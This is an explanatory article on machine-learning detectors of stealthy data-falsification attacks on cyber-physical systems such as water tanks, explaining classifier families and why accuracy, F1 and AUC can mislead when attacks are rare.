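# Machine-learning classifiers as detectors of stealthy attacks on cyber-physical systems

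## Process data, manipulated readings and the classifiers that watch them

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers measure and control. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) gives power grids, water and gas networks and transport as examples. The computers act on sensor readings, so anyone who can alter the readings can steer the process without touching the equipment. The same paper judges authentication, access control and cryptography inadequate on their own. A correctly signed message from a compromised device, for example, can still carry a false reading.

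Machine-learning classifiers are one proposed second line of defence. A classifier is a program that learns from recorded examples to sort new data into classes, here "normal" and "attack". A detector is any program that reads data from the process or its network and raises an alarm when the data suggest that an attack is under way. Researchers have built detectors from most of the standard classifier families and have often reported high scores. How well those scores predict performance against a stealthy attacker depends on what the detector reads, its training data and what the attacker knows about it.

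### A tank, a sensor and a pump

In a simple example, a town's water tank is 5 m tall with a floor of 50 m². A sensor reports the water level to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs the same short set of rules over and over. The controller starts the pump when the level falls to 2 m and stops it when the level reaches 4 m. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. It delivers 100 m³ an hour and the town draws 60 m³, so the level rises 0.8 m an hour with the pump on and falls 1.2 m an hour with it off. The sensor, controller, pump and water form a loop, because the pump changes the level that the sensor measures. An operator in a control room watches the level on a screen.

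If the reported level sticks at 3 m while the pump is running, the controller never receives the 4 m reading that would make it stop the pump, and the tank overflows two and a half hours later. If the reading sticks while the pump is off, the tank runs dry in about the same time. The screen shows 3 m throughout in both cases. A high-level alarm set at 4.5 m does not sound during the overflow because it uses the same sensor. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, point out that many plants rely on fixed limits like this one, which give little or no protection when the reported state stays in range while the real one drifts away.

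A broken sensor could cause the same flood, but an attacker can choose the false value and when to send it, and has access to both directions of the control loop. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a control station and a plant connected by a network. The station sends commands, the plant returns measurements, and an attacker may corrupt either. Every command therefore has a sent and a received version, and every reading has a measured and a reported version. Attacks that falsify data in this way are called deception attacks, unlike denial-of-service attacks, which block the link and are hard to overlook.

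*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued in April and updated in July by the FBI, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the NSA and other agencies, reported that intruders had altered control logic and the values on operators' displays at water, energy and government facilities. The changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without its operators being alerted. On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency published *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), which named no perpetrator. Since 27 July, water utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, with effects that included lost monitoring, lost pressure and flooding. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple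 states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published in November by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, follows one group, with targets in the United States and Britain, from defacing operator screens to manipulating safety controls. Much of the July disruption was easy to notice, since an operator who loses the screen knows that something is wrong. Detectors of process manipulation are meant to catch attacks closer to those in the joint advisory, which altered displays and disabled alarms.

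### Stealthy and adaptive attacks

An attack is stealthy with respect to a particular detector when it leaves that detector's score at or near its normal level. For example, a level reading stuck at 3 m won't trigger an alarm that checks for readings above 4.5 m, but it is easy to detect with a program that compares the level with the running pump. Li and colleagues observe that researchers usually define stealth with respect to one type of detector, and that an attack that evades a detector built on a state-estimating model of the plant may still be caught by another type.

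They also give a stricter notion that does not depend on the detector. An attack is undetectable if the data available to the defender are identical to what they would have been with no attack. No classifier can detect such an attack, because its input is the same either way. However, the available data depend on where they are collected. The control station has the command it sent and the reading it received, while instruments at the plant would have the command that arrived and the true level. In the linear systems that Li and colleagues analyse, some attacks are undetectable from the control station, but any attack that changes the plant's behaviour shows in the plant-side data. For the tank, an independent float switch that the attacker cannot reach may help more than a better classifier.

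Even for a single detector, "stealthy" has several meanings. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) uses it for attacks that trigger no alarm. Hashemi and colleagues find this definition too loose. The detector they study computes the residual, which is the difference between a reported reading and the value expected from a model of the process, and raises an alarm when a scaled square of the residual exceeds a threshold. Sensor noise occasionally pushes this score over the threshold even without an attack. An attack that triggers no alarms therefore produces fewer than usual, and an attentive operator might wonder why. So they distinguish "zero-alarm" attacks from "hidden" ones, under which alarms continue at their usual rate.

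Stealth can also depend on the controller. The 2021 experiments compared controllers with and without integral action, a correction that keeps growing while an error persists. With integral action, the sensor attack did more damage to the process but could no longer stay stealthy.

An adaptive attack is one that somebody chose or adjusted in response to the detector it faces. It may still fail, so an adaptive attack is not always stealthy. A crude attack can also be stealthy if it happens to fall in a detector's blind spot, as with the stuck reading and the 4.5 m alarm. The distinction matters when reading evaluations, because a test on a fixed set of recorded attacks measures how well a detector catches those attacks but provides little evidence of what happens once an attacker adjusts to it. Studies also differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. Hashemi and colleagues assume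 perfect knowledge of the plant and the detector, plus control of every sensor, and defend this the way engineers defend designing buildings for a thousand-year earthquake.

### What a detector reads

Some detectors monitor network traffic. *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) describes classifiers for the fast messages that protective devices in electrical substations exchange. These classifiers use message headers, message contents, the time between arrivals and jumps in the sequence numbers. Such a detector can catch a message that comes from the wrong place or at the wrong moment, but it has much less evidence to work with when a compromised controller sends punctual, well-formed messages that contain a false level.

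Other detectors use process data, which consists of recorded sensor readings, actuator states and commands. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes the physics-based version, which compares measurements with the predictions of a mathematical model of the system. A classifier trained on process data does something similar without an explicit model. It learns from examples, for instance, that the water level rises while a pump runs. It cannot detect an intruder who is exploring the network but has not yet interfered with the water, because that activity leaves no trace in the level readings.

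Detectors usually judge a window, a short stretch of data, as one unit. For the tank, let a window be ten minutes, and let the detector reduce it to two numbers: m, the minutes for which the pump ran, and d, the change in reported level in centimetres. At ordinary demand the arithmetic of the tank gives

d ≈ 3.3m − 20

so the level rises 13 cm if the pump ran throughout and falls 20 cm if it never ran. On a graph of d against m, normal windows lie along this sloping line, blurred a little by noise and by the town's varying thirst. Windows with a stuck reading lie along the flat line d = 0. The two lines cross at m = 6. A tank whose pump switched off after six minutes has risen 8 cm and fallen 8 cm, and in these two numbers it looks exactly like a stuck sensor. No classifier can separate two windows that its inputs make identical, however well its builders train it.

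### How each classifier reaches a decision

A support vector machine decides by which side of a boundary a window falls on. In its simplest form the boundary is a straight line, and training places it so that the gap to the nearest examples on either side is as wide as possible. Those nearest examples, the support vectors, alone determine where it runs. A straight line is no use for the tank, because stuck windows lie below the normal ones when the pump is on and above them when it is off. Practitioners then bring in a kernel, a function that measures how alike two windows are. A common one is K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 for identical windows and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that γ sets. The score of a new window x is

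f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where the xᵢ are the support vectors, yᵢ is +1 for an attack and −1 for a normal window, and training supplies the weights αᵢ and the constant b. A positive score means an alarm. A full ten minutes of pumping with no rise is close to the stuck examples, so their terms dominate and the score comes out positive. For a window unlike anything in the training data, every K is near 0 and the score falls back to b. The verdict on a truly new kind of attack then hangs on the sign of a constant.

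A one-class support vector machine can be trained without attack examples. Training fits a boundary around the normal windows, and a parameter called ν limits the fraction of them that can fall outside it, so ν = 0.01 allows at most 1%. With the same kernel, a window far from all the training data falls outside the boundary and raises an alarm.

A random forest consists of decision trees, each of which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the pump ran for more than eight minutes, and the next whether the level rose by less than 5 cm. If both answers are yes, the tree labels the window an attack. Training grows several hundred trees, each on a different random resample of the windows, and limits each question to a random subset of the measurements so that the trees make different mistakes. The score is the share of trees that end in "attack", so 430 out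 of 500 gives 0.86. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which uses data from a gas control system and a water storage tank, reports that a single tree consistently did worse than a forest in preliminary experiments. But forests extrapolate badly. Every question compares a measurement with a cut-off that came from the training data, and the answer is the same for all values beyond the outermost cut-off. This pump cannot raise the level by more than 33 cm in ten minutes, even if nobody in town uses any water. If the training data contained no rises larger than that, a reported rise of 40 cm may end up in the same branch as an ordinary rise of 13 cm and be classified as normal.

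Gradient boosting also adds up trees, but it builds them one after another, each to correct the sum so far. If 5% of the training windows are attacks, the starting estimate for every window is 0.05. That is off by 0.95 for each attack and by −0.05 for each normal window, and the first small tree fits those errors. Training adds a fraction of its output to the running score, recomputes the errors and fits the next tree:

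Fₖ(x) = Fₖ₋₁(x) + η hₖ(x)

Here hₖ is the new tree and η, often around 0.1, keeps each correction small. A final step converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. For the tank, an early tree might pick out the windows with the pump on and no rise, a later one the windows with the pump off and no fall, and still later ones the harder cases near the crossing. Because each new tree focuses on the remaining errors, boosting is often more precise than a forest, but it is also more likely to fit mistakes in the labels, such as an attack start time recorded ten minutes late.

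A feed-forward neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Two units are enough for the tank. If e = 3.3m − 20 is the expected change and d is the reported change, one unit can compute max(0, e − d) and the other max(0, d − e). Their sum is the absolute difference between the two changes, and an output unit can raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold such as 5 cm. A stuck reading scores 13 with the pump on, 20 with it off, and about 0 at six pump minutes, which is the crossing again. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly shifting them a little in the direction that reduces errors on the examples. In a network with dozens of sensors, the units seldom match anything an engineer could name.

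Convolutional networks use the sequence of readings instead of a summary. They slide small filters along the time axis, each a short row of weights that gives a large output wherever the readings match its shape. One filter might respond to a sudden step, such as the jump when a false value replaces a true one, and another to a flat stretch. The same filter moves over the whole window, so it can pick up a pattern at any point in the ten minutes. Using the sequence resolves the crossing at m = 6, because a real tank's level rises and then falls from minute to minute, while the stuck reading stays flat.

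A recurrent network reads the data one step at a time, computing a new internal state from the current readings and the previous state, hₜ = φ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + c), where training sets the weights W, U and c, and φ is a nonlinear function. The widely used long short-term memory network adds gates that control how much of the old state to keep. This memory matters for discrepancies that grow slowly. If the reported level falls a further 1 cm behind the true one in each window, no single window looks odd, yet after a day the gap is 1.4 m. A recurrent network can in principle accumulate these small differences, but ordinary measurement errors accumulate too. In this tank, a flow meter that is 1% off would produce an apparent gap of nearly 30 cm a day without any attack.

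An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. Engineers usually train it on normal data alone. Normal tank windows lie along a line relating pumping time to the rise in level, so one number in the middle layer is enough to describe them. From that number, the second half of the network can reconstruct both ten minutes of pumping and the 13 cm rise that goes with it. Given ten minutes of pumping and no rise, the network can only return something near the line. The mismatch between input and output, called the reconstruction error, is the score. Engineers commonly set the threshold using held-out normal data, for instance at the value that 99% of those windows stay below. The layers may be feed-forward, convolutional or recurrent. The width of the middle layer needs care, because a network with too much room reproduces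 attacks as accurately as normal data.

### Training with and without attacks

These families differ more in their training data than in what they can represent. A supervised detector trains on labelled examples of both normal operation and attacks. Forests, boosted trees, two-class support vector machines and neural networks with an "attack" output normally work this way. A normal-only detector, such as an autoencoder or a one-class support vector machine, trains on normal operation and flags departures from it.

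Supervised training teaches a detector to separate attacks from everything else, including behaviour that is odd but harmless, but it requires labelled data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls labelled datasets costly, error-prone and impractical at scale, especially for new threats, and adds that where attacks are rare, training can bias a classifier towards the majority class. Few utilities have a stock of recorded attacks on their own plant, so researchers stage them on test rigs or in simulation, and the detector is trained only on attacks that its builders thought of. Supervised learning suits targets that resemble the training data, according to *A systematic review of metaheuristics-based and machine learning-driven intrusion detection systems* (2025), but attackers have no reason to make their attacks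 resemble it.

Normal-only training avoids that condition but produces more false alarms. For example, a fire crew might open a hydrant and draw an extra 40 m³ an hour from the tank. If the pump is running and the town and the hydrant together use all the water it delivers, the tank level stays constant. In m and d, this looks identical to a stuck sensor. If the training data contain no fires, the one-class machine and the autoencoder will both raise an alarm because the window is unusual, even though there is no attack. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices* identifies rare but benign behaviour as the typical source of false positives for such methods. A meter on the outflow would distinguish the two cases here, so the choice of measurements can matter more than the choice of classifier. Many papers call normal-only training unsupervised, but it still requires some labelling,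 because someone has to confirm that the training period contained no attack.

### Four outcomes

Whatever the classifier, each window ends in one of four ways.

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack under way** | True positive: the level is stuck, the pump is running and the operator gets a warning | False negative: the level is stuck and nobody hears of it |
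| **Normal operation** | False positive: the fire crew's hydrant sets off the alarm | True negative: an ordinary ten minutes |

Accuracy, recall and precision are all ratios of these four counts. Nearly every classifier described above produces a graded score, and the counts depend on the threshold applied to it. Lowering the threshold turns some false negatives into true positives and some true negatives into false positives. For the residual detector of Hashemi and colleagues, each threshold corresponds exactly to a known rate of false alarms when the noise follows the assumed bell curve, and no finite threshold brings that rate to zero.

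A classifier that checks one tank every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day, so wrongly flagging 1% of normal windows produces one or two false alarms daily. A utility with fifty such tanks would have about seventy a day, and operators who see that many learn to dismiss them. An attacker might even cause false alarms deliberately. Li and colleagues warn of manipulations directed at the monitoring system itself, which increase false alarms and can cut production while the process is otherwise sound.

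The count also depends on the unit. The overflow in the tank takes two and a half hours, or fifteen windows. If each window is counted separately, a detector that flags only the first window gets one true positive and fourteen false negatives, even though its warning comes in time to prevent the overflow. A detector that flags only the last window gets the same score, although the water has already reached the rim by then.

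## What accuracy, recall and false-alarm rate reveal and conceal

A detector's published scores are calculated from the numbers of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN) in a test.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attack samples that raise an alarm |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of normal samples that raise an alarm |
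| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | Share of all samples with the right label |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | Average of recall and the share of normal samples with the right label |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

Recall is calculated only from attack samples and the false-positive rate only from normal ones, so neither depends on the ratio of attack to normal samples in the test set. Precision, accuracy and F1 use both kinds, so they can change substantially with that ratio even if the detector stays the same.

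F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.01 have a plain average of 0.505 but an F1 of 0.02. The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It leaves out true negatives, so correctly classifying normal windows does not directly raise the score. If a detector sorts samples into several classes, such as normal operation and two kinds of attack, researchers calculate an F1 for each class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a class with twenty samples counts as much as a class with twenty thousand.

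### A test with equal numbers of attack and normal windows

Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 normal windows and 1,000 attack windows. Five detectors might score as follows.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Normal windows flagged | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarms | 0 | 0 | 50% | undefined | 0 |
| Always alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Alarms at random, half the time | about 500 | about 500 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
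| 6% recall, 5% false-positive rate | 60 | 50 | 50.5% | 54.5% | 0.11 |
| 50% recall, 5% false-positive rate | 500 | 50 | 72.5% | 90.9% | 0.65 |

On a test set of 1,000 attack windows and 1,000 normal windows, a detector can reach about 50% accuracy without reading the data. A detector that never alarms gets every normal window right and every attack wrong, and one that always alarms does the reverse. A detector that alarms at random with any probability p flags about 1,000p attacks and correctly ignores about 1,000(1 − p) normal windows, for a total of about 1,000 correct out of 2,000.

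With equal numbers of each kind, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy and simplifies to

accuracy = ½ + (recall − false-positive rate) / 2

At 50% balanced accuracy, recall equals the false-positive rate. The detector alarms as often in normal operation as during an attack, so the operator learns nothing from an alarm.

The detector with 6% recall is 50.5% accurate, yet it misses 940 attacks out of 1,000, so accuracy near 50% does not mean that a detector catches half of the attacks. A detector that caught half, with the same false-positive rate, would be 72.5% accurate. To be only 50% accurate, it would also have to flag half of the normal windows, which for a single tank judged every ten minutes means 72 false alarms a day. In one scenario in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting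 program, was 51.2% accurate and missed 91.3% of the attack samples, a recall of about 9%.

The half point above chance may be luck. If the windows are independent, the difference between 60 flagged attacks and 50 flagged normal windows has a standard error of about 10. A detector with no ability to distinguish attacks from normal operation would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

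On a balanced test, stealthy attacks can push a detector's accuracy to 50% or slightly below. Hashemi and colleagues distinguish "hidden" attacks from "zero-alarm" attacks. During a hidden attack, alarms continue at their usual rate, so recall equals the false-positive rate and accuracy is 50%. A zero-alarm attack triggers no alarms, so recall is 0, and a detector with a 5% false-positive rate has an accuracy of 47.5%. Accuracy slightly below 50% is therefore not necessarily due to a mistake in the experiment.

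F1 has a different weakness, in that it can be high even when a detector raises many false alarms. In the table, the program that always alarms has a slightly higher F1 than the detector that catches half of the attacks and rarely raises a false alarm. *Data4Cyber* (2026), which provides labelled data from power-distribution management systems, reports two simple baseline detectors with a recall of 1.000 and an F1 of 0.825 that also flagged 64% of the normal samples. Their precision of 0.703 implies that about 60% of the samples in that test were attacks, so a program that always alarmed would have an F1 of 0.75.

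Many papers leave out the number that would expose this. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), a review of research on network detectors, found that recall, F1, accuracy and precision were the most common measures and that false-positive rates were rare. A reader can often recover the missing figure. If a share π of the test samples are attacks, then

false-positive rate = 1 − (accuracy − π × recall) / (1 − π)

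For the detector with 50.5% accuracy and 6% recall on the balanced set, the false-alarm rate is 1 − (0.505 − 0.03) / 0.5 = 0.05. Rounding in the published scores can make this calculation inaccurate when attacks make up nearly all of the test set, but otherwise it is a useful check.

### A bad threshold or no separation

An accuracy near 50% can also come from a detector that separates attacks from normal operation well but has a badly set threshold. If such a detector flags only the ten most extreme attack windows and no normal ones, it gets 1,010 of the 2,000 windows right, which is again 50.5%. A lower threshold might make this detector very useful, but no threshold would much improve the one with 6% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

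To find out which problem a detector has, researchers calculate its recall and false-positive rate at every possible threshold and plot one against the other. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It starts at (0, 0), where nothing raises an alarm, and ends at (1, 1), where everything does. AUC is the area under it:

AUC = ∫₀¹ recall(u) du

where u is the false-positive rate. The same number is also a probability. If s₁ is the score of a randomly chosen attack sample and s₀ the score of a randomly chosen normal one, then

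AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

For the water tank, let the score be the difference in centimetres between the reported and expected changes in level. Suppose that three windows with a stuck reading score 20, 13 and 1, and that two normal windows score 2 and 0.5. The attack window has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of attack and normal windows, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. This calculation does not involve a threshold. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), choosing a threshold is a separate decision that the ROC curve does not settle, and the customary 0.5 is appropriate when attacks and normal samples are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful. Neither condition is likely to hold at a water plant.

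Here are the two detectors with 50.5% accuracy again, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the badly set detector could reach 90% recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Accuracy at current threshold | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak separation | 50.5% | 0.53 | 1.3% | 6% | 23% |
| Threshold far too high | 50.5% | 0.98 | 73% | 90% | 98% |

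For the weak detector, recall stays close to the false-positive rate wherever the threshold goes. The other detector needs only a new setting.

Both problems occur in practice. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) scored the residuals of five published detectors by how far they lay from their normal range, allowing for how residuals usually vary together. They set each detector's threshold at the value that 99% of its normal training scores stayed below, so about 1% of normal time steps should have raised an alarm. In one set of recordings, from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, about 80% of the normal time steps in the test data raised an alarm for four of the five detectors, because their normal residuals had shifted since training.

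At that threshold, the detectors NSIBF and TranAD look almost equally bad. NSIBF had 94.1% recall, an 80.3% false-positive rate and a balanced accuracy of 57%, while TranAD had 93.4%, 78.3% and just under 58%. Their AUCs, however, were 0.836 and 0.428. Shi and colleagues then replaced the fixed threshold with one that followed the scores of the preceding hours. NSIBF kept 71.1% recall with only 3.3% false positives, while TranAD detected 1.0% of attack samples and flagged 2.2% of normal ones. NSIBF's poor result was therefore mainly due to the threshold, whereas TranAD's scores did not separate attacks from normal operation. Part of TranAD's weakness came from a single long attack, but even without it the AUC was 0.542, still close to chance.

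A new threshold may not be enough to make a detector with a good AUC perform well. GDN, another detector in the comparison, had an AUC of 0.814, close to that of NSIBF, but with the moving threshold it had only 16.4% recall and a 10.4% false-positive rate. Recall rose to 35.1% and the false-positive rate fell to 1.3% when Shi and colleagues also updated their description of GDN's normal residuals.

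*Diff-DDoS* (2026), which tests detectors for cyber-physical systems on 5G networks, reports an extreme case of a bad threshold. A convolutional network had an AUC of 1.0 for floods of text messages but an F1 of only 4.82%, because most attack scores were below the default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.05, a value chosen on separate validation data, raised F1 to 99.55% with no false positives. A higher threshold cannot add false positives, so precision was perfect at both settings and recall must have risen from about 2.5% to 99%. Recalibration was not enough for silent calls, another attack in the study. After changes to the training, the average AUC was 0.85, but F1 at the calibrated threshold was still only 48.5%, with large differences between training runs.

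AUC gives false-positive rates that nobody would accept the same weight as acceptable ones. Half of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers thresholds that flag more than half of all normal samples. On HAI, another industrial testbed, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same GDN residuals. The AUCs differed modestly, at 0.842 and 0.890, but at a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 43% for one method and 67% for the other. The recall comparison would matter much more to an engineer who must keep alarms within a fixed limit.

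Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, therefore recommend following the ROC curve only as far as a tolerable false-positive rate and calculating the area up to that point. If α is the limit, the version that Shi and colleagues use is

bounded AUC = (1/α) ∫₀^α recall(u) du

This metric is the average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to α. A random detector scores α/2, so when α is 1%, chance level is 0.005, not 0.5.

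AUC also averages over attacks and gives longer ones more weight. The same GDN detector had an overall AUC of 0.89 on HAI, but its AUC for the 50 separate attack periods ranged from 0.25 to 0.999. In the period with the lowest AUC, the detector usually scored the attack lower than normal operation.

### Where the threshold came from

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is useful for diagnosis, but researchers usually read it off the ROC curve of the test data, which requires labels that an operator does not have when choosing a threshold. Arp and colleagues list this among their ten common pitfalls, because tuning a threshold on the test data easily produces over-optimistic results and the same operating point can be hard to reproduce in real traffic. The remedy is to choose the threshold on a validation set kept separate from the test set. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of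 data for industrial control systems, also criticizes choosing thresholds afterwards on test data. Precision, recall and F1 all depend on that choice, so the reported figures may reflect the design of the evaluation more than the quality of the detector.

A threshold set without test data can still produce more false alarms than intended. In the HAI comparison, Shi and colleagues also set thresholds on normal development data alone, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The scoring rule with the better AUC caught 72.1% of attack samples but flagged 2.19% of normal ones, more than four times the intended rate. The other rule caught 38.4% of attack samples and flagged 0.51% of normal ones. The better choice for an operator depends on how many false alarms the control room can handle, which AUC does not measure.

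### When most of the data are normal

Recordings from a working system are mostly normal, and on such data accuracy errs in the opposite direction, making poor detectors look good. In *On the Performance of Cyber-Biomedical Features for Intrusion Detection in Healthcare 5.0*, for example, Lui, Siqueira and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers on data from a laboratory medical monitoring system, in which body sensors send measurements such as pulse, temperature and oxygen saturation through a gateway to a server. Each sample combines eight of these measurements with 35 network features. Of the 16,318 samples, 2,046 (12.5%) are attacks, so a program that never raised an alarm would be 87.5% accurate.

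The attacks fall into two classes, "data alteration" and "spoofing". According to WUSTL (Washington University in St. Louis), which published the dataset, the spoofing attacker, despite the name, only reads packets on their way to the server, while data alteration changes them. All four classifiers had a recall of at least 0.99 on data alteration, so the failures in this study were in detecting eavesdropping and do not show that the classifiers accepted false readings.

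Lui and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for each class but not overall accuracy, which can be estimated from their figures. The test set had about 3,263 samples. The random forest labelled 222 spoofing samples as benign and the support vector machine 237, and both made few other errors.

| Classifier | Overall accuracy (calculated) | Macro-F1 (calculated) | Spoofing recall | Spoofing precision |
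|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | about 97% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Decision tree | about 96% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Random forest | about 93% | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Support vector machine | about 93% | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

XGBoost found nearly three quarters of the spoofing samples and the support vector machine found almost none, yet all four classifiers look adequate on accuracy, with XGBoost only slightly ahead. The test had only about 240 spoofing samples, so missing all of them lowers accuracy by about seven points. Macro-F1 reveals the problem because spoofing makes up a third of the average however rare it is. The support vector machine's precision of 1.00 hides the problem because it is based on only the two or three samples that the classifier labelled as spoofing.

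*A Comprehensive Survey on Intrusion Detection Systems for Healthcare 5.0* (2025) warns that on the same data, a model predicting mostly benign samples could achieve deceptively high accuracy, so the survey relies mainly on F1.

Surprisingly, a single decision tree did much better than a forest. Lui and colleagues suggest that the forest tends to favour the largest class and that the support vector machine's kernel may not capture the pattern of spoofing. It may also be that more of the forest's trees voted for spoofing on spoofing samples than on normal ones, but too few to classify them as spoofing. A lower threshold would then recover many of them. Precision and recall at one threshold cannot distinguish this from a real lack of separation, but an AUC for spoofing, or its recall at a few false-positive rates, would.

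The good results are also open to doubt. Body temperature was one of the strongest features for detecting spoofing. Lui and colleagues suggest that the attack may have disturbed the biomedical data, but an attacker who only reads packets has no effect on a patient's temperature. A more likely explanation is that the wearer happened to be warmer or cooler during the spoofing sessions, and XGBoost learned to recognise those sessions. If so, even its recall of 0.72 would not carry over to another patient.

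Accuracy can also hide a large loss of recall when conditions change. Arp and colleagues show this with a detector of malicious Android apps. They trained and tested it on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones, which came first from Chinese app markets and then from Google Play as well. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The detector had originally succeeded partly by recognising which market an app came from.

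*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* found that researchers still report accuracy on heavily unbalanced industrial data. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that more than half used inappropriate performance measures at least in part.

### One attack window in a thousand

Even 12.5% is a far higher share of attacks than a plant would normally see. Suppose that one window in 1,000 belongs to an attack, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal windows, which is 4,995. The precision is 90 / 5,085, or about 1.8%. An operator who investigates every alarm will find about 55 false ones for each real one.

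In general, if a share π of all windows are attacks,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The same detector has very different scores on different test sets:

| Share of attack windows | Accuracy | Accuracy of a program that never alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50% | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 94.4% | 87.5% | 72% | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 1.8% | 0.03 |

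Accuracy rises even as the alarms become nearly useless. In the last row, the detector is also less accurate than a program that never raises an alarm.

Detecting every attack would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. With recall unchanged, cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision to 15%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of all alarms to be real.

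People tend to overlook the rarity of attacks when they interpret an alarm, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick ones.

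Axelsson then considers a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, make 20 relevant records in a million. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a recall of 0.7, 58% would be genuine at that rate. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expects that nobody would care about them by then. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what a detector can do. Axelsson acknowledges that the number of intrusions is an assumption, but the result does not depend on its exact value. With twice as many intrusions and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, precision would still be only about 4%.

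Because attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is also less informative than it looks. In the example with one attack window in 1,000, 99.9% of all windows are normal, and the share rises only to 99.99% among windows without an alarm.

Arp and colleagues list the base-rate fallacy as a pitfall and illustrate it with a detector that has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With one attack for every hundred normal samples, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones, even though its ROC curve looks excellent. They found the fallacy fully present in only 10% of the 30 papers they examined, but 77% of the papers' authors who responded to a survey agreed that it occurs frequently in security research.

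They recommend precision and recall for rare attacks but warn that these can mislead if a dataset contains unrealistically many attacks. The warning applies to much of the research on industrial systems, because researchers stage attacks close together to collect enough examples. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a precision of 72% on data with 12.5% attacks falls to 1.8% when attacks make up 0.1% of the data, and readers have to do that conversion themselves. At that rate, the two *Data4Cyber* baselines with an F1 of 0.825 would have a precision below 0.2%.

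The conversion requires an estimate of how common attacks are, which a plant that has never been attacked cannot provide. False alarms per day are easier to use because engineers can count them during normal operation. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* recommends reporting them with the delay before detection, and *Sherlock* (2025), a power-grid dataset, recommends counting detected attacks and false alarms instead of scoring each point in time. For the water tank, a 5% false-positive rate means about seven false alarms a day. To keep them to one a month at most, the rate must be about 0.02%.

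A test set with 1,000 normal windows is too small to confirm that a detector raises no more than one false alarm a month. Even if the detector flags none of them, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about thirteen false alarms a month. To be reasonably confident of one a month or fewer, engineers would need roughly 13,000 normal windows without an alarm, which is three months of uninterrupted operation.

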